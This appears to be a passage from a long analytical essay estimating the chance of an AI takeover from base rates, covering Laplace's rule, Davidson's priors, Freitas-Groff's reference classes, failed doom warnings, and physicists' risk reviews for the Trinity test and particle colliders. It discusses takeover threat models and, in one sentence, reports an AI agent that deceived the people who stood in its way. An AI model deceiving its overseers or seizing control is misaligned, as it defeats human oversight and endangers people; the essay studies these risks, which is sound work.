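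The unit of time is arbitrary too. If we count the period since late 2022 as 48 months instead of four years, Laplace's rule gives a three-year risk of 42% instead of 37.5%. Sevilla and Erdil (2022) corrected this in *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*. If an event has not occurred in T years, their formula gives a t/(T + t) chance that it occurs in the next t years, which is 43% here whatever the unit. They warn that the formula still does badly when an event was always likely to take a long time and people have only been watching for a short time. The formula also doesn't determine the start date, which affects the result far more than the unit does.

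Davidson (2021) had to deal with all of this in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, which forecast a different event, the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). He defined AGI as software able to do virtually any mental task as well as a human and at no greater cost. He imagined someone isolated since 1956 who had heard only how much effort was going into AI and that nobody had built AGI yet. Using Laplace's rule, this person would give AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2036. Davidson considered that too high, because the same rule gave the researchers of 1956 a 91% chance of succeeding within ten years.

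He solved this by replacing the 50% for the first year with a figure based on experience. He looked at how long scientific fields have taken to reach ambitious goals, how often a technology transforms work and society, and how quickly mathematicians settle well-known conjectures (about 1 in 170 a year). From these he chose a first-year chance of about 1 in 300, with a plausible range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. He called the result a semi-informative prior because it uses some knowledge about similar projects but none about how close AI has come to the goal.

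In the simplest version of Davidson's method, if the chance of success in the first year is 1 in N, the chance after n years of failure is 1/(N + n). The 64 years of failure up to 2020 therefore lower a starting chance of 1 in 300 only to 1 in 364. Davidson illustrates this with a traveller who sees ten dry days in an unfamiliar country. If she had expected rain every other day, her estimate of the chance of rain tomorrow falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 12. It falls only from 1 in 50 to 1 in 60 if she had expected rain to be that rare, because she would have expected ten dry days anyway.

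We can use the same formula for a takeover. The table gives the risk over the next three years for different first-year chances and numbers of years counted.

| Chance in the first year | 70 years counted | 4 years counted | No years counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 4.1% | 37.5% | 75% |
| 1 in 10 | 3.7% | 19% | 25% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 2.9% |
| 1 in 300 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

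If all 70 years count as trials, the risk stays near or below 4% whatever the prior, but if only the last four count, it can be anywhere from 1% to 37.5%, depending almost entirely on the prior. So the record is a strong argument against Christiano only if the early decades count as trials.

The years since 1956 probably should not count as trials of an AI takeover. Davidson starts counting when failure becomes evidence about later success. For AGI, 1956 is a sensible choice, because researchers were trying to build it from then on and might have found it easy. But the computers of 1970 were not powerful enough to carry out a takeover. In his later piece, Davidson makes the same point about the Gherkin, which could not collapse before 2003 because it did not exist. *On AI Doom* finds much of the talk about godlike AI unreasonable, but still concludes that a takeover would probably require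 superintelligence, in which case there have been no trials so far.

Medical researchers face a similar question when a drug seems to have no side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises them to ask how many patients took the drug, for how long, and how thoroughly anyone looked for harm. If the patients had actually received sugar pills, researchers could learn nothing about the drug from the absence of side effects, however many patients there were.

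A middle position is to count recent years for more than early ones, which Davidson also tried for AGI. His central estimate for 2036 was 4% when he treated each calendar year as a trial, 8% when he measured trials by the growth of research effort, and 15% when he measured them by the computing power used to train the largest systems. The last figure was higher partly because he also gave weight to a later start date. His overall estimate, which combined these approaches, was 8%. Rapid growth puts many more trials into the coming decade than into a typical past one. A similar count for takeovers would give a figure somewhere between the first two columns of the table, but there is no agreed way to decide how many years of the 1970s should count as one year of the 2020s.

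A commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called Davidson's method useless because research has no clear "first trial" whose probability one could estimate. Davidson argues that the trials don't have to be literally real, since his conclusions depend on the inputs and other models give similar results. This is a fair defence of the method as a way to set a prior, but he concedes that it leaves out what some consider the most important evidence, which is how close AI systems are and how fast they are getting closer. Without that evidence, the method can't show whether the next three years will resemble the last seventy.

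### The record as evidence

The absence of a takeover counts against a hypothesis only to the extent that the hypothesis predicted one by now. Suppose one person thinks AI will become dangerous at a level of ability that no system has reached, and another thinks it will never become dangerous. Both expected no takeover up to December 2026. Its absence is equally likely on either view (a Bayes factor of 1), so it should not move anyone from one view to the other.

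The record of zero takeovers counts against people who saw danger earlier. If the risk of takeover had been 10% a year since 1956, the chance of getting through 70 years without one would have been about 1 in 1,600, so we can reject that hypothesis. The record is much weaker evidence against a risk of 10% a year that began in late 2022. Under that hypothesis, the chance of no takeover so far was 66%, compared with 100% if there was never any risk. An observer who initially considered these two hypotheses equally likely should now give the 10% hypothesis a probability of about 40%.

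The record says even less about a risk that has been rising. Suppose that the annual risk doubles every year and will be 10% in the coming year. It was then 5% in the past year, 2.5% in the year before that, and so on back. The chance of reaching today without a takeover was about 90%. Against the view that there was no risk, the hypothesis falls from 50% to:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1) = 47%

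If the doubling continued, the risk would be 10%, 20% and 40% in the next three years, which together give a 57% chance of takeover. The entire history of AI therefore lowers our trust in this hypothesis by only three percentage points, even though it makes a takeover by the end of 2029 more likely than not. The equal trust at the start was only for illustration, so this doesn't make the hypothesis plausible, but the case against it has to rest on something other than the record. There has been even less time to test Christiano's own forecast. Only about one percentage point of the 4% he gave in September for the following year would fall in the months up to December.

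*On AI Doom* gives an example of a small total that hid rapid growth. On 26 February 2020, the head of the World Health Organization pointed out that the 6.3 billion people outside China had fewer than 3,000 coronavirus cases. But each case was leading to two or three more, and two months later more than 200,000 people had died. Nobody knows whether the risk of an AI takeover is growing this way. But the abilities a takeover would require are growing, and a count of past takeovers would not show that until it was too late.

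Failed warnings are a better argument for the sceptics than the absence of takeovers. One version, quoted on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, is that AI safety researchers worried first about models trained with 10²³ arithmetic operations and then about models trained with ten times as many, and both turned out to be safe. How much this should hurt their credibility depends on how likely they said a disaster was. If someone gave each of four generations of models a 50% chance of causing a disaster and none did, an observer's trust in him should fall from 50% to about 6%. If he gave each a 10% chance, it should fall only to 40%.

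Each safe generation of AI also does little to show that the next one will be safe. If a shelf has held while someone kept adding books, it can bear the present load, but whether it can bear twice as much depends on the screws. A run of successes is more informative when every trial was about equally dangerous, but even then it can mislead, as when the Space Shuttle returned safely from 24 missions before Challenger broke apart in 1986. The record on nuclear war has a further problem, because people can study it only if they survived.

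### Does uncertainty make AI safe?

So far, the record provides little evidence in either direction. Cowen argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody at the start of the printing press foresaw what it would do. He was relaxed about this ignorance and concluded that the right attitude is "radical agnosticism", in which every specific scenario, including extinction, is a distant possibility.

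Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to argue that because a situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. He gave the example of astronomers seeing a hundred-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. They would have no base rate for such a visit and no way to tell what the aliens wanted, but few people would find that reassuring.

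He also considered the argument that extinction is only one possibility among many. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries, or traders who want to buy uranium. If we list a hundred such possibilities, and in only one of them they kill everyone, that doesn't make the risk 1%. The length of the list depends on how finely we divide the harmless outcomes, and there is no reason to think the entries are equally likely. The same applies to AI. Cowen is right that any detailed story is improbable, including Christiano's, but a takeover could happen in many ways, and the forecast covers all of them.

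Alexander says that if we know nothing at all about a statement, we should give it a probability of 50%. This rule has a similar weakness, because it depends on dividing the possibilities into two. If we divide the future into takeover, peaceful coexistence and a halt to AI progress, the same reasoning gives a takeover a one in three chance. Laplace's rule had this problem when it gave the Gherkin a 50% chance of collapse. Alexander does not use his rule for AI, where he put the risk of extinction at 33% after long thought, but it would be a poor starting point for anyone else.

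His reply is also somewhat unfair to Cowen, who relied on more than uncertainty. Cowen argued that the long period of stability was ending with or without AI, so stopping AI would not restore it. He had also funded some alignment work. Cowen's essay is a better argument for going ahead with AI than for believing that the risk is small.

A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten used the starship argument against Alexander's side. The reader suggested that a fleet of Vogons, the aliens who demolish Earth in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, might be on its way now, and that advanced AI might be the only hope of stopping it. With no evidence that this is false, the reader asked, are we willing to take the chance? If a missing base rate were enough to justify alarm, we would have to be alarmed about anything new. It would also justify opposite policies, since the possible Vogon fleet is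 a reason to build AI faster.

The obvious difference is that astronomers have seen the starship, while nobody has seen the Vogons. One side in the discussion similarly distinguished between extrapolating from well-supported models of the world and making something up. A sceptic replied that he understood the distinction, and that predictions of superintelligence were made up. By December 2026 this was harder to maintain than when he wrote it, because AI models could do a week's programming and one agent had deceived the people who stood in its way. But nobody has yet seen the system that would take over, so AI falls somewhere between the starship and the Vogons, and where exactly depends on evidence about AI systems.

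The sceptics are right that a takeover within three years should start with a low probability. With Davidson's first-year chance of 1 in 300, the table gives about 1% whichever years we count. Some would start lower, because he chose that figure for AGI, which could arrive without a takeover. Getting from 1% to the 15% that Christiano gave in September for three years would require evidence with a Bayes factor of about 17, and getting to an even chance would require a factor of 99.

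A Bayes factor of 17 is a demanding standard, but people meet it in ordinary life. A positive result from a medical test that detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people has a Bayes factor of 18. In *Holden Karnofsky emails me on transformative AI* (2022), an email that Cowen published on Marginal Revolution, Karnofsky said that the main use of work like Davidson's was to rebut the idea of "a giant burden of proof". That seems right, at least for estimates like 15%. An estimate of 50% would need much stronger evidence, and rapid progress alone could not provide it.

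Sceptics also have to avoid counting the record twice. If someone starts at 1% because nothing like a takeover has ever happened, she can't lower her estimate again for the same reason. She can still argue that 1% is the wrong place to start. *You Are Moving Out Of Your Reference Class* reports that Christiano himself considers such disputes inevitable, because a broad class of cases can hide what is special about the new one, while a narrow class contains too few cases to give a useful rate. Comparing AI with past inventions leads to a starting estimate well below 1%, while comparing it with the arrival of a more capable species leads to one far above.

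## Zach Freitas-Groff's search for comparable events

In 2023, the economist Freitas-Groff collected comparisons of this kind and put numbers on them. He wrote his study for a contest run by Open Philanthropy (2023), a foundation that funds research on AI risk. The foundation asked how likely losing control of AGI would be to cause an existential catastrophe if developers built AGI by 2070. An existential catastrophe is one that permanently destroys humanity's prospects. The judges' answers ranged from about 5% to about 50%. Open Philanthropy awarded the study a second prize, worth $37,500.

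### The case for looking at other cases first

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman once worked with a group writing a high school textbook. Everyone in the group, including a curriculum expert, expected to finish in about two years. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar groups had done. About 40% had never finished, and the others had taken seven to ten years. The expert also rated their own group as slightly below average. The book took eight years and nobody ever used it, according to *The outside view*.

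In 1993, Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* that people tend to treat their problem as unique, base their forecasts on their plans, and neglect past statistics. They called this the inside view. They thought the outside view, which starts from what happened in similar cases, was much more likely to give a realistic estimate. Philip Tetlock, who studies people with unusually accurate forecasts, found that the best of them usually start from a base rate and then adjust it.

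Freitas-Groff relies on this research and adds two reasons of his own for looking at past cases. Most people have no feeling for very small probabilities, so someone who considers a risk unlikely may say 1% without knowing whether 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000 is closer. Past cases can at least suggest the right order of magnitude. We can also use them to test general claims about intelligence. For example, if intelligent beings tend to seize resources, we should see this in animals too.

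### Six classes and two outcomes

Freitas-Groff estimated the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction, and separately the share of humanity's resources that it would come to control. Neither quite matches the contest's question. Extinction is too narrow because AI could subjugate people without killing them all, and control of resources is too broad because AI could run much of the economy on people's behalf and leave them better off. The evidence for the two also differs, since humans have never gone extinct but newcomers have often captured other creatures' resources.

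He gave the most weight to species that were much more capable than those around them. About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals) died out after humans arrived, and humans now use about half of the world's land. But other intelligent animals have not had such effects. As the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith has pointed out, chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. Freitas-Groff therefore also divided the human figures by the number of great ape species (8) and of primate species (450), which turns 50% into about 6% and 0.1%. He also included mammals that people brought to islands. Each new predator raised a given bird species' chance of dying out by about 0.6 percentage points, while new plant-eaters did not raise it.

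Freitas-Groff gave the second-most weight to known threats to human survival, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. An asteroid more than ten kilometres wide hits the Earth about once every 150 million years. He expects figures like this to be too low for AI, because an accident is unlikely to kill everyone, but a system pursuing a goal might.

Freitas-Groff gave the other four classes much less weight. Governments and companies combine many minds and so are in some sense more intelligent than any individual. Government spending equals about 44% of the American economy. For product defects, he looked at recalls of cars, drugs and meat. Manufacturers recall more than half of all car models within fifty years, but hardly any of those defects resemble a catastrophe. For existing AI systems, he used a database of incidents to estimate the risk of extinction and forecasts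 of automation to estimate control. So few incidents had killed anyone that none of the statistical distributions he tried fitted the data, and he considers the resulting extinction figures almost worthless.

The result for the last class, past inventions, depends heavily on how the inventions are counted. Freitas-Groff went through a list of historic inventions and picked out those he could imagine leading to something like extinction. None of them had caused it. He then applied the Jeffreys prior, counting these inventions instead of years without a takeover.

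When Freitas-Groff counted every threatening invention separately, he got a risk of 0.61%, which implies 81 inventions. When he grouped them into distinct categories, he got 5%, which implies nine. He also estimated how many past inventions would have worried him, based on the share of today's emerging technologies that come with plausible warnings of extinction. That gave about seven inventions and a risk of 6.33%. The highest estimate is about ten times the lowest, although all three are based on the same history.

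A short list also provides little evidence against a high risk. If each threatening invention had a 5.5% chance of ending humanity, the chance of surviving 81 of them would be only 1%. With seven inventions, the risk from each would have to be about 49% for survival to be that unlikely. He thinks even the 0.61–6.33% range is probably too high, since the calculation starts from a 50% risk and ignores how long humans have survived other dangers. For control of resources, he used the share of major inventions that transformed the world, which he put at 1.25% to 17.8%. These figures depend less on the prior because some inventions did transform the world.

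### How the averages differ

Freitas-Groff combined these very different estimates using two kinds of average, the arithmetic mean and the geometric mean. If one comparison gives a risk of 10% and another gives 0.001%, the arithmetic mean is about 5%. The geometric mean, which for two numbers is the square root of their product, is 0.1%, or fifty times lower. He calculated the geometric mean from odds instead of probabilities, but this makes little difference when the risks are small. Since a single zero would reduce the geometric mean to zero, he replaced zeros with the next lowest estimate.

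These are his results for the first fifty years of superhuman AI:

| Class | Extinction, arithmetic | Extinction, geometric | Control, arithmetic | Control, geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | 6.7% | 0.5% | 6.0% | 0.014% |
| Known extinction threats | 0.005% | 0.0004% | – | – |
| Past inventions | 3.9% | 2.8% | 14% | 9% |
| Governments and companies | – | – | 20% | 29% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% | 31% | 56% |
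| Product defects | 2.3% | 0.06% | – | – |
| All classes, weighted | 3.8% | 0.03% | 16% | 26% |

The arithmetic and geometric means differ most for the resources that newly dominant species control. Individual estimates range from 50% to less than one in ten billion, and the arithmetic mean is more than 400 times the geometric mean. Over ten years, the ratio is about 1,200.

Which mean is better depends on why the estimates disagree. Suppose a coin flip decides which of two bags we draw a ball from. If 10% of the balls in one bag are red and 0.001% in the other, our chance of drawing a red ball is the arithmetic mean, about 5%. Someone who doesn't know whether AI is more like a new species or an asteroid is in a similar position. The geometric mean is better suited to several rough measurements of one quantity, where some may be ten times too high and others ten times too low. The arithmetic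 means therefore seem more appropriate here, although they depend heavily on how much weight the highest estimates get.

Freitas-Groff concluded that the classes support a prior for AI-caused extinction by 2070 of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6, depending on how one interprets and combines them. The range for AI control of the resources humans now have is 5% to 60%. He was surprised that control came out so much higher than extinction. He thinks the risk of an existential catastrophe, which includes a permanent loss of power, should lie between the two.

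Freitas-Groff calls the study rough, and some of its numbers can't be right. In the class of AI systems so far, the geometric mean for extinction (0.14%) is higher than the highest single estimate in the published table (0.10%). The fifty-year figure of 26% for control is also doubtful, because it should fall between the geometric means for the first ten years (0.8%) and the whole future (3.3%).

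A share of resources is also different from a chance of takeover. An AI certain to run a sixth of the economy under human direction would produce the same 16% as a one-in-six chance that AI takes everything, but only the second case involves a takeover in Christiano's sense.

### The first ten years

For a forecast about the next few years, the ten-year figures matter more. Across all classes, the average chance of extinction within ten years is 1.0% by the arithmetic mean and 0.007% by the geometric mean. The average share of resources under AI control is 14% by the arithmetic mean and 0.8% by the geometric mean. The ten years begin when superhuman AI arrives, and these figures don't include an estimate of when that will be.

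Humans took thousands of years to wipe out the megafauna, so Freitas-Groff had to decide what ten years of AI would correspond to. He gave half the weight to the assumption that AI would need as much time as humans did, in which case the risk in the first ten years is about zero. He gave the other half to the assumption that the amount of computation matters rather than the time. He estimated a chance of about 25% that, within ten years, AI would perform as many computations as all humans had before the megafauna died out. Multiplying the 50% loss of species by this chance and by the half weight gives a ten-year risk of about 6% (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5).

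The megafauna extinctions also provide some evidence about speed. Humans arrived suddenly in the Americas and Australia, and 62–80% of the megafauna there died out, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where humans did not arrive suddenly. Freitas-Groff compares this with the worry that AI could improve too fast for people to adapt. The comparison is suggestive for Christiano's forecast, which depends on a jump within months, but large animals could hardly have prepared for humans even with a warning.

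We can use these averages to get a rough starting point for that forecast. If a takeover has a 25% chance of causing extinction, as Greenblatt estimates, a 1.0% risk of extinction implies about a 4% risk of takeover in the first ten years of superhuman AI. This is probably too low, because that estimate includes deaths up to 300 years later. Treating the whole 14% share of resources as a chance of total control gives a figure that is probably too high. Someone who gives superhuman AI an even chance of arriving within three years would halve the two figures, to 2% and 7%, though part of that risk would fall after the three years.

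Christiano's September figure for three years was 15%. Reaching it from 7% takes evidence with a Bayes factor of a little over 2, and reaching it from 2% takes almost 9. Both factors are smaller than the 17 needed from Davidson's 1% because the calculation already assumes an even chance of superhuman AI within three years. Anyone who based that assumption on recent AI progress can't count the progress again as evidence. Using the geometric mean for extinction would lower the starting point to about 1 in 7,000.

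### Reference class tennis

People disputed this method long before the study. In an online debate about AI, the economist Robin Hanson (2005) proposed in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that events that supposedly resemble nothing else could be given a class made up of all the cases in which someone predicted such an event. One could then see how often the event happened. His opponent Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about superintelligence, replied that Hanson had a good idea of the answer when he chose the class, and might as well have picked predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson thought that inside views are so often bad that even a crude outside view is usually a big improvement.

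Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, where he called the problem "reference class tennis". One of his opponents had dismissed the intelligence explosion by grouping it with beliefs in a coming new world, which had supposedly never come true. Hanson compared it with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry. Growth sped up each time, so he extrapolated that the economy would next double every week or two. Yudkowsky chose the origin of life and the beginning of human design, after which the old patterns were no longer a guide. One of these comparisons will look obvious once we know what AI does, but we can't yet tell which.

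Yudkowsky accepts base rates when the new case is about as similar to the old ones as they are to each other. If a student handed in her last three essays a day or two before the deadline, she will probably do the same with the next, whatever she is planning. Self-improving AI and the invention of farming are much less alike than two essays. Hanson replied in the comments that inside and outside views differ in degree. He thought both sides should discuss how reliable their concepts are, including Yudkowsky's "intelligence" and "self-improving".

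*Contrarianism and reference class forecasting* suggests that the problem disappears if people agree on the reference class in advance, as they can when they forecast the cost of public projects. It is too late to do that with AI, because everyone already knows which comparison favours which side. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and deny that an AI catastrophe has a suitable reference class.

Freitas-Groff replies that base rates are only a starting point. Even if there are many possible classes, some are more plausible than others, and their spread gives a sense of which estimates are reasonable. They also show what a person has to believe to reach an extreme figure. To start at one in a million, a person has to treat AI much like an asteroid. In his study, only the loss of megafauna after humans arrived gives an extinction risk of 50% or more, so anyone who starts that high must think that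 AI will affect us as humans affected mammoths, and that the harmless record of the other apes is irrelevant.

This defends the exercise well but its averages less well, because he chose the weights using his own judgment. Kahneman's group learned that it would need seven to ten years, if it finished at all, while the highest of Freitas-Groff's priors for extinction is more than 1,600 times the lowest. His results are most useful for arguing against people who are sure that the risk is negligible or that extinction is the default.

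### Predictions of doom that failed

Many sceptics prefer to use past predictions of doom, a class that Freitas-Groff did not include. If we count a thousand people who wrongly announced the end of the world, the Jeffreys prior gives the next one a 0.05% chance of being right. But most of them were prophets who had no evidence, and a forecast based on tests of AI systems isn't obviously the same kind of thing. If we count only lasting fears among experts, *On AI Doom* found just one earlier case, nuclear weapons, and the chance becomes 25%, a figure that comes almost entirely from the prior.

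Sceptics often cite individual examples instead of a count. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Desperately Trying To Fathom The Coffeepocalypse Argument* (2024), Scott Alexander discusses a popular example, that people once feared coffee but it turned out to be harmless. He replies that people also worried too little about tobacco, leaded petrol and the tensions before the First World War. Anyone using the coffee story as evidence would have to show that false alarms are more common than neglected dangers, and he doubts that anyone has. He adds that everyone already knew some fears were unfounded, so another example from someone who went looking for one shouldn't change anyone's mind.

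Alexander admits that his own side does the same. He had liked the story of the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to do it with a nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is no better as evidence about superintelligence than the coffee example.

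His answer works well against single examples, but less well against a careful survey of long-range predictions of catastrophe, which might well find that most of them failed. The examples of tobacco and leaded petrol don't help much here, because they show that people overlook dangers, not that forecasters can predict an unprecedented one.

Later that year, an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) discussed people who repeat the same warning. In its example, a patient wants to try an experimental drug, and his doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe. He takes it and is fine. She repeats the warning at 250 mg and at 500 mg, and he is fine both times. He decides that she is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. Alexander argues that "it may happen now" is not a failed prediction just because the event has not happened yet.

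Suppose the doctor thinks there is a 50% chance that the drug is harmless and a 5% chance that it becomes fatal at each of ten increasing doses. After three safe doses, the probability she gives to the drug being able to kill should fall from 50% to 41%. But the chance that the next dose will be fatal rises from 5% to 5.9%, because fewer doses remain. After nine safe doses, she should be 91% sure that the drug is harmless, but the tenth dose has a 9% chance of killing the patient, which is higher than the risk from any earlier dose.

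So both sides are partly right, and the same goes for warnings about successive generations of AI. The calculation works only because the doctor's list ends at ten doses. If she kept adding higher doses, she would never have to admit she was wrong. Christiano's forecasts have deadlines, so in this respect they are better than a warning that AI will become dangerous some day.

The drug example also relies on the fact that almost any drug is fatal in a large enough dose, whereas people dispute whether there is any level of ability at which AI would take over. Alexander's argument gives a reason not to ridicule repeated warnings, but one still needs other reasons to believe them.

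### The charge that AI is always "different"

Some critics complain that no comparison could ever count as evidence against the fear of an AI takeover. If they mention that earlier inventions didn't destroy humanity, people who hold that fear reply that AI is different. If they point to an obstacle, such as the slowness of armies and ministries, the same people reply that a sufficiently intelligent system would get around it. The critics can't cite the harmlessness of existing systems either, because the danger is supposed to come from future ones. They add that historians with full archives still argue about what ended slavery, so nobody should trust a prediction about superintelligence deduced from the concept of intelligence.

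This is a fair criticism of anyone who never says what the future system could do or when it would exist. But part of the general argument can be tested, and Freitas-Groff tested it by comparing species. If superior intelligence reliably led to domination, other clever animals should have dominated their surroundings too. Most have not, which is some evidence against the simplest version of the argument.

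Christiano's forecast can be tested more directly, without waiting for a takeover. If the automation of AI research stalls at work that requires judgment, or if AI does all the research and progress hardly speeds up, he will have been wrong about steps his forecast depends on.

Sceptics can protect their view in the same way. Someone who classes AI with past inventions regardless of what it can do will see no reason for concern until a takeover has happened. If AI is unlike anything before it, that removes a reason for a low estimate but doesn't provide a reason for a high one. Anyone who rejects the comparison with past inventions for that reason has to explain why the comparison with humans and mammoths is any better.

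## The first atomic test and the particle colliders

Physicists have twice had to judge whether an experiment might destroy the world when there were no past cases to count. The first was the 1945 test of the atomic bomb, which some of them feared would set fire to the atmosphere. The second, from 1999, was a series of particle colliders, which smash pieces of atoms together at nearly the speed of light. Both times, the physicists calculated what would happen from laws they already trusted instead of looking for a reference class. For the colliders, they also looked for places in nature where similar collisions had already happened.

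### Igniting the atmosphere

According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere at a meeting in Berkeley in 1942. Air is mostly nitrogen, and at a high enough temperature two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy. If the bomb fused enough of them, the energy might heat the next layer of air until it fused too, and so on around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, travelled to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, an expert on how very hot gas cools. They concluded that they needed more experiments. Hans Bethe, the head of theory at Los Alamos, estimated that the chance was very low. But by the Trinity test in July 1945, nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

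Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument for safety in a secret report the year after the test. They compared how fast very hot air gains energy from fusion with how fast it loses energy as its electrons give off X-rays. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so the energy escapes instead of heating the next layer. The fire can spread only if the air gains energy faster than it loses it.

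The physicists didn't know the fusion rate, so they chose one that was almost certainly too high, but the air still lost more energy than it gained at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the temperature rose, to a minimum of about 1.6 at more than 100 billion degrees. Nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million degrees, where the margin is much larger because nitrogen nuclei seldom fuse. Their positive charges keep them apart.

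The three physicists still wanted further work, because their argument was complex and had little experimental support. In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the fusion rates, without directly telling the experimenters what the measurements were for. Wiescher and Langanke write that fusion turned out to be less likely than the report had assumed.

### Three in a million

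The best-known number from this episode has no calculation behind it. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported an interview in which Compton said he would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had been greater than three in a million, and that the calculations had put it slightly lower. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2003) found it hard to see where such a figure could have come from. The report by Konopinski, Marvin and Teller gives neither a probability nor results from which to derive one. Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, and Bethe suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and called it "far, far too large".

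Even the number is uncertain. Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* puts it at slightly less than one in three million, nine times lower. Bethe told Horgan that before Trinity he was completely certain the atmosphere would not burn, and worried only that a part he had helped design might fail.

Compton apparently never corrected Buck, so Kent infers that Compton did say something of the kind. If so, the figure is better evidence of how much risk he would accept than of the actual risk of the test. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

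### Cosmic rays as a natural experiment

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together. After alarming press reports, the laboratory's director asked four physicists to examine the danger, as *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues considered three possible disasters. One was a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Another was a collapse of empty space into a state of lower energy, which would spread through the universe at the speed of light. The third was a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter made of an unusual mix of quarks, the particles inside protons and neutrons. A strangelet with a negative charge might attract ordinary nuclei and convert them into more of itself until it consumed the planet.

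They had theoretical reasons to reject all three. They also had evidence from cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have been colliding with matter and each other for billions of years. About 10⁴⁷ collisions comparable to RHIC's have occurred in the part of the universe from which a collapse of space would already have reached us. RHIC was to produce about 2 × 10¹¹. If one collision in 10⁴⁷ could trigger a collapse, the chance that RHIC would do so is:

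(2 × 10¹¹) / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶

This reasoning is much like the rule of three, but it uses an enormous number of trials, whereas the record of AI has at most 70 doubtful ones.

Strangelets are harder to exclude this way. Cosmic rays have not turned the Moon into strange matter, but they hit it at nearly the speed of light, so any strangelet they made would also move very fast and probably break up in its next collision. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could emerge slowly enough to survive. *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?* (Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, 1999) therefore considers the rare cases in which two cosmic rays meet head-on in space. Slow strangelets made there would end up in newly forming stars and make them explode. Astronomers see too few exploding stars for this to happen often, which limits the risk from ten years of RHIC to 2 in 100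 million.

This argument also has a gap. A strangelet that lasted only a fraction of a second would decay long before it reached a star, but at RHIC it might have time to start absorbing the matter around it. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged this, replied that no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily bad physics, and relied mainly on the theory.

### What the first limits meant

Kent objected to the way physicists had presented their limits on the risk from RHIC, though he did not claim that the collider was dangerous. With six billion people alive, even a limit of 2 in 100 million allows for 120 expected deaths. He doubted that anyone would have approved the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The most cautious limit from the Brookhaven review, 1 in 100,000, allows for 60,000. Alvaro De Rújula, who led the panel at the European laboratory CERN, called it "absurd" to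 multiply the limit by the world's population. Kent pointed out that British rules on nuclear waste weighed probability against deaths in much the same way. Applied to everyone on Earth, they would require a risk far below 10⁻¹⁵ a year.

Some of the reassurances were wrong. Dar and his co-authors wrote that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But if the risk were as high as their limit allowed, RHIC would produce an average of one dangerous strangelet in that time, which means a 63% chance of destroying the Earth.

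The first version of the Brookhaven review said that a limit of about 1 in 10,000 on the chance of disaster left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later suggested how the review could have made this mistake. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would already have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would have had practically no chance of surviving, so the Moon's survival looks like overwhelming evidence of safety. But if RHIC had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster, we would expect only one such strangelet, and the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving. The Moon's survival therefore rules out near-certain disaster but not a 1 in 10,000 risk, which nobody would accept.

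The reviewers removed the reassuring phrases after Kent's criticism. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never sought a new authorization, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the old version.

Kent also stressed that these numbers were upper limits. The true risk could be zero, and according to accepted theory it was. Both sides expected the Earth to survive RHIC, so its survival does not settle their dispute.

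### Black holes at the LHC

The next debate was about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which CERN was about to start near Geneva. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* that cosmic rays hitting the Earth had already produced the equivalent of the LHC's entire planned programme about 100,000 times. The main worry was microscopic black holes, which the LHC might produce if space has extra dimensions. Stephen Hawking had predicted that they would evaporate almost at once. Physicists broadly agree with him, but no experiment has directly confirmed it.

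Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if Hawking was wrong and these black holes didn't evaporate. Most would start with an electric charge. If they kept it, the Earth or the Sun would stop any that cosmic rays produce, and both have survived billions of years of cosmic rays. A neutral black hole from a cosmic ray would fly through, so the survival of the Earth and the Sun doesn't show that a neutral black hole would be harmless if it stayed inside them.

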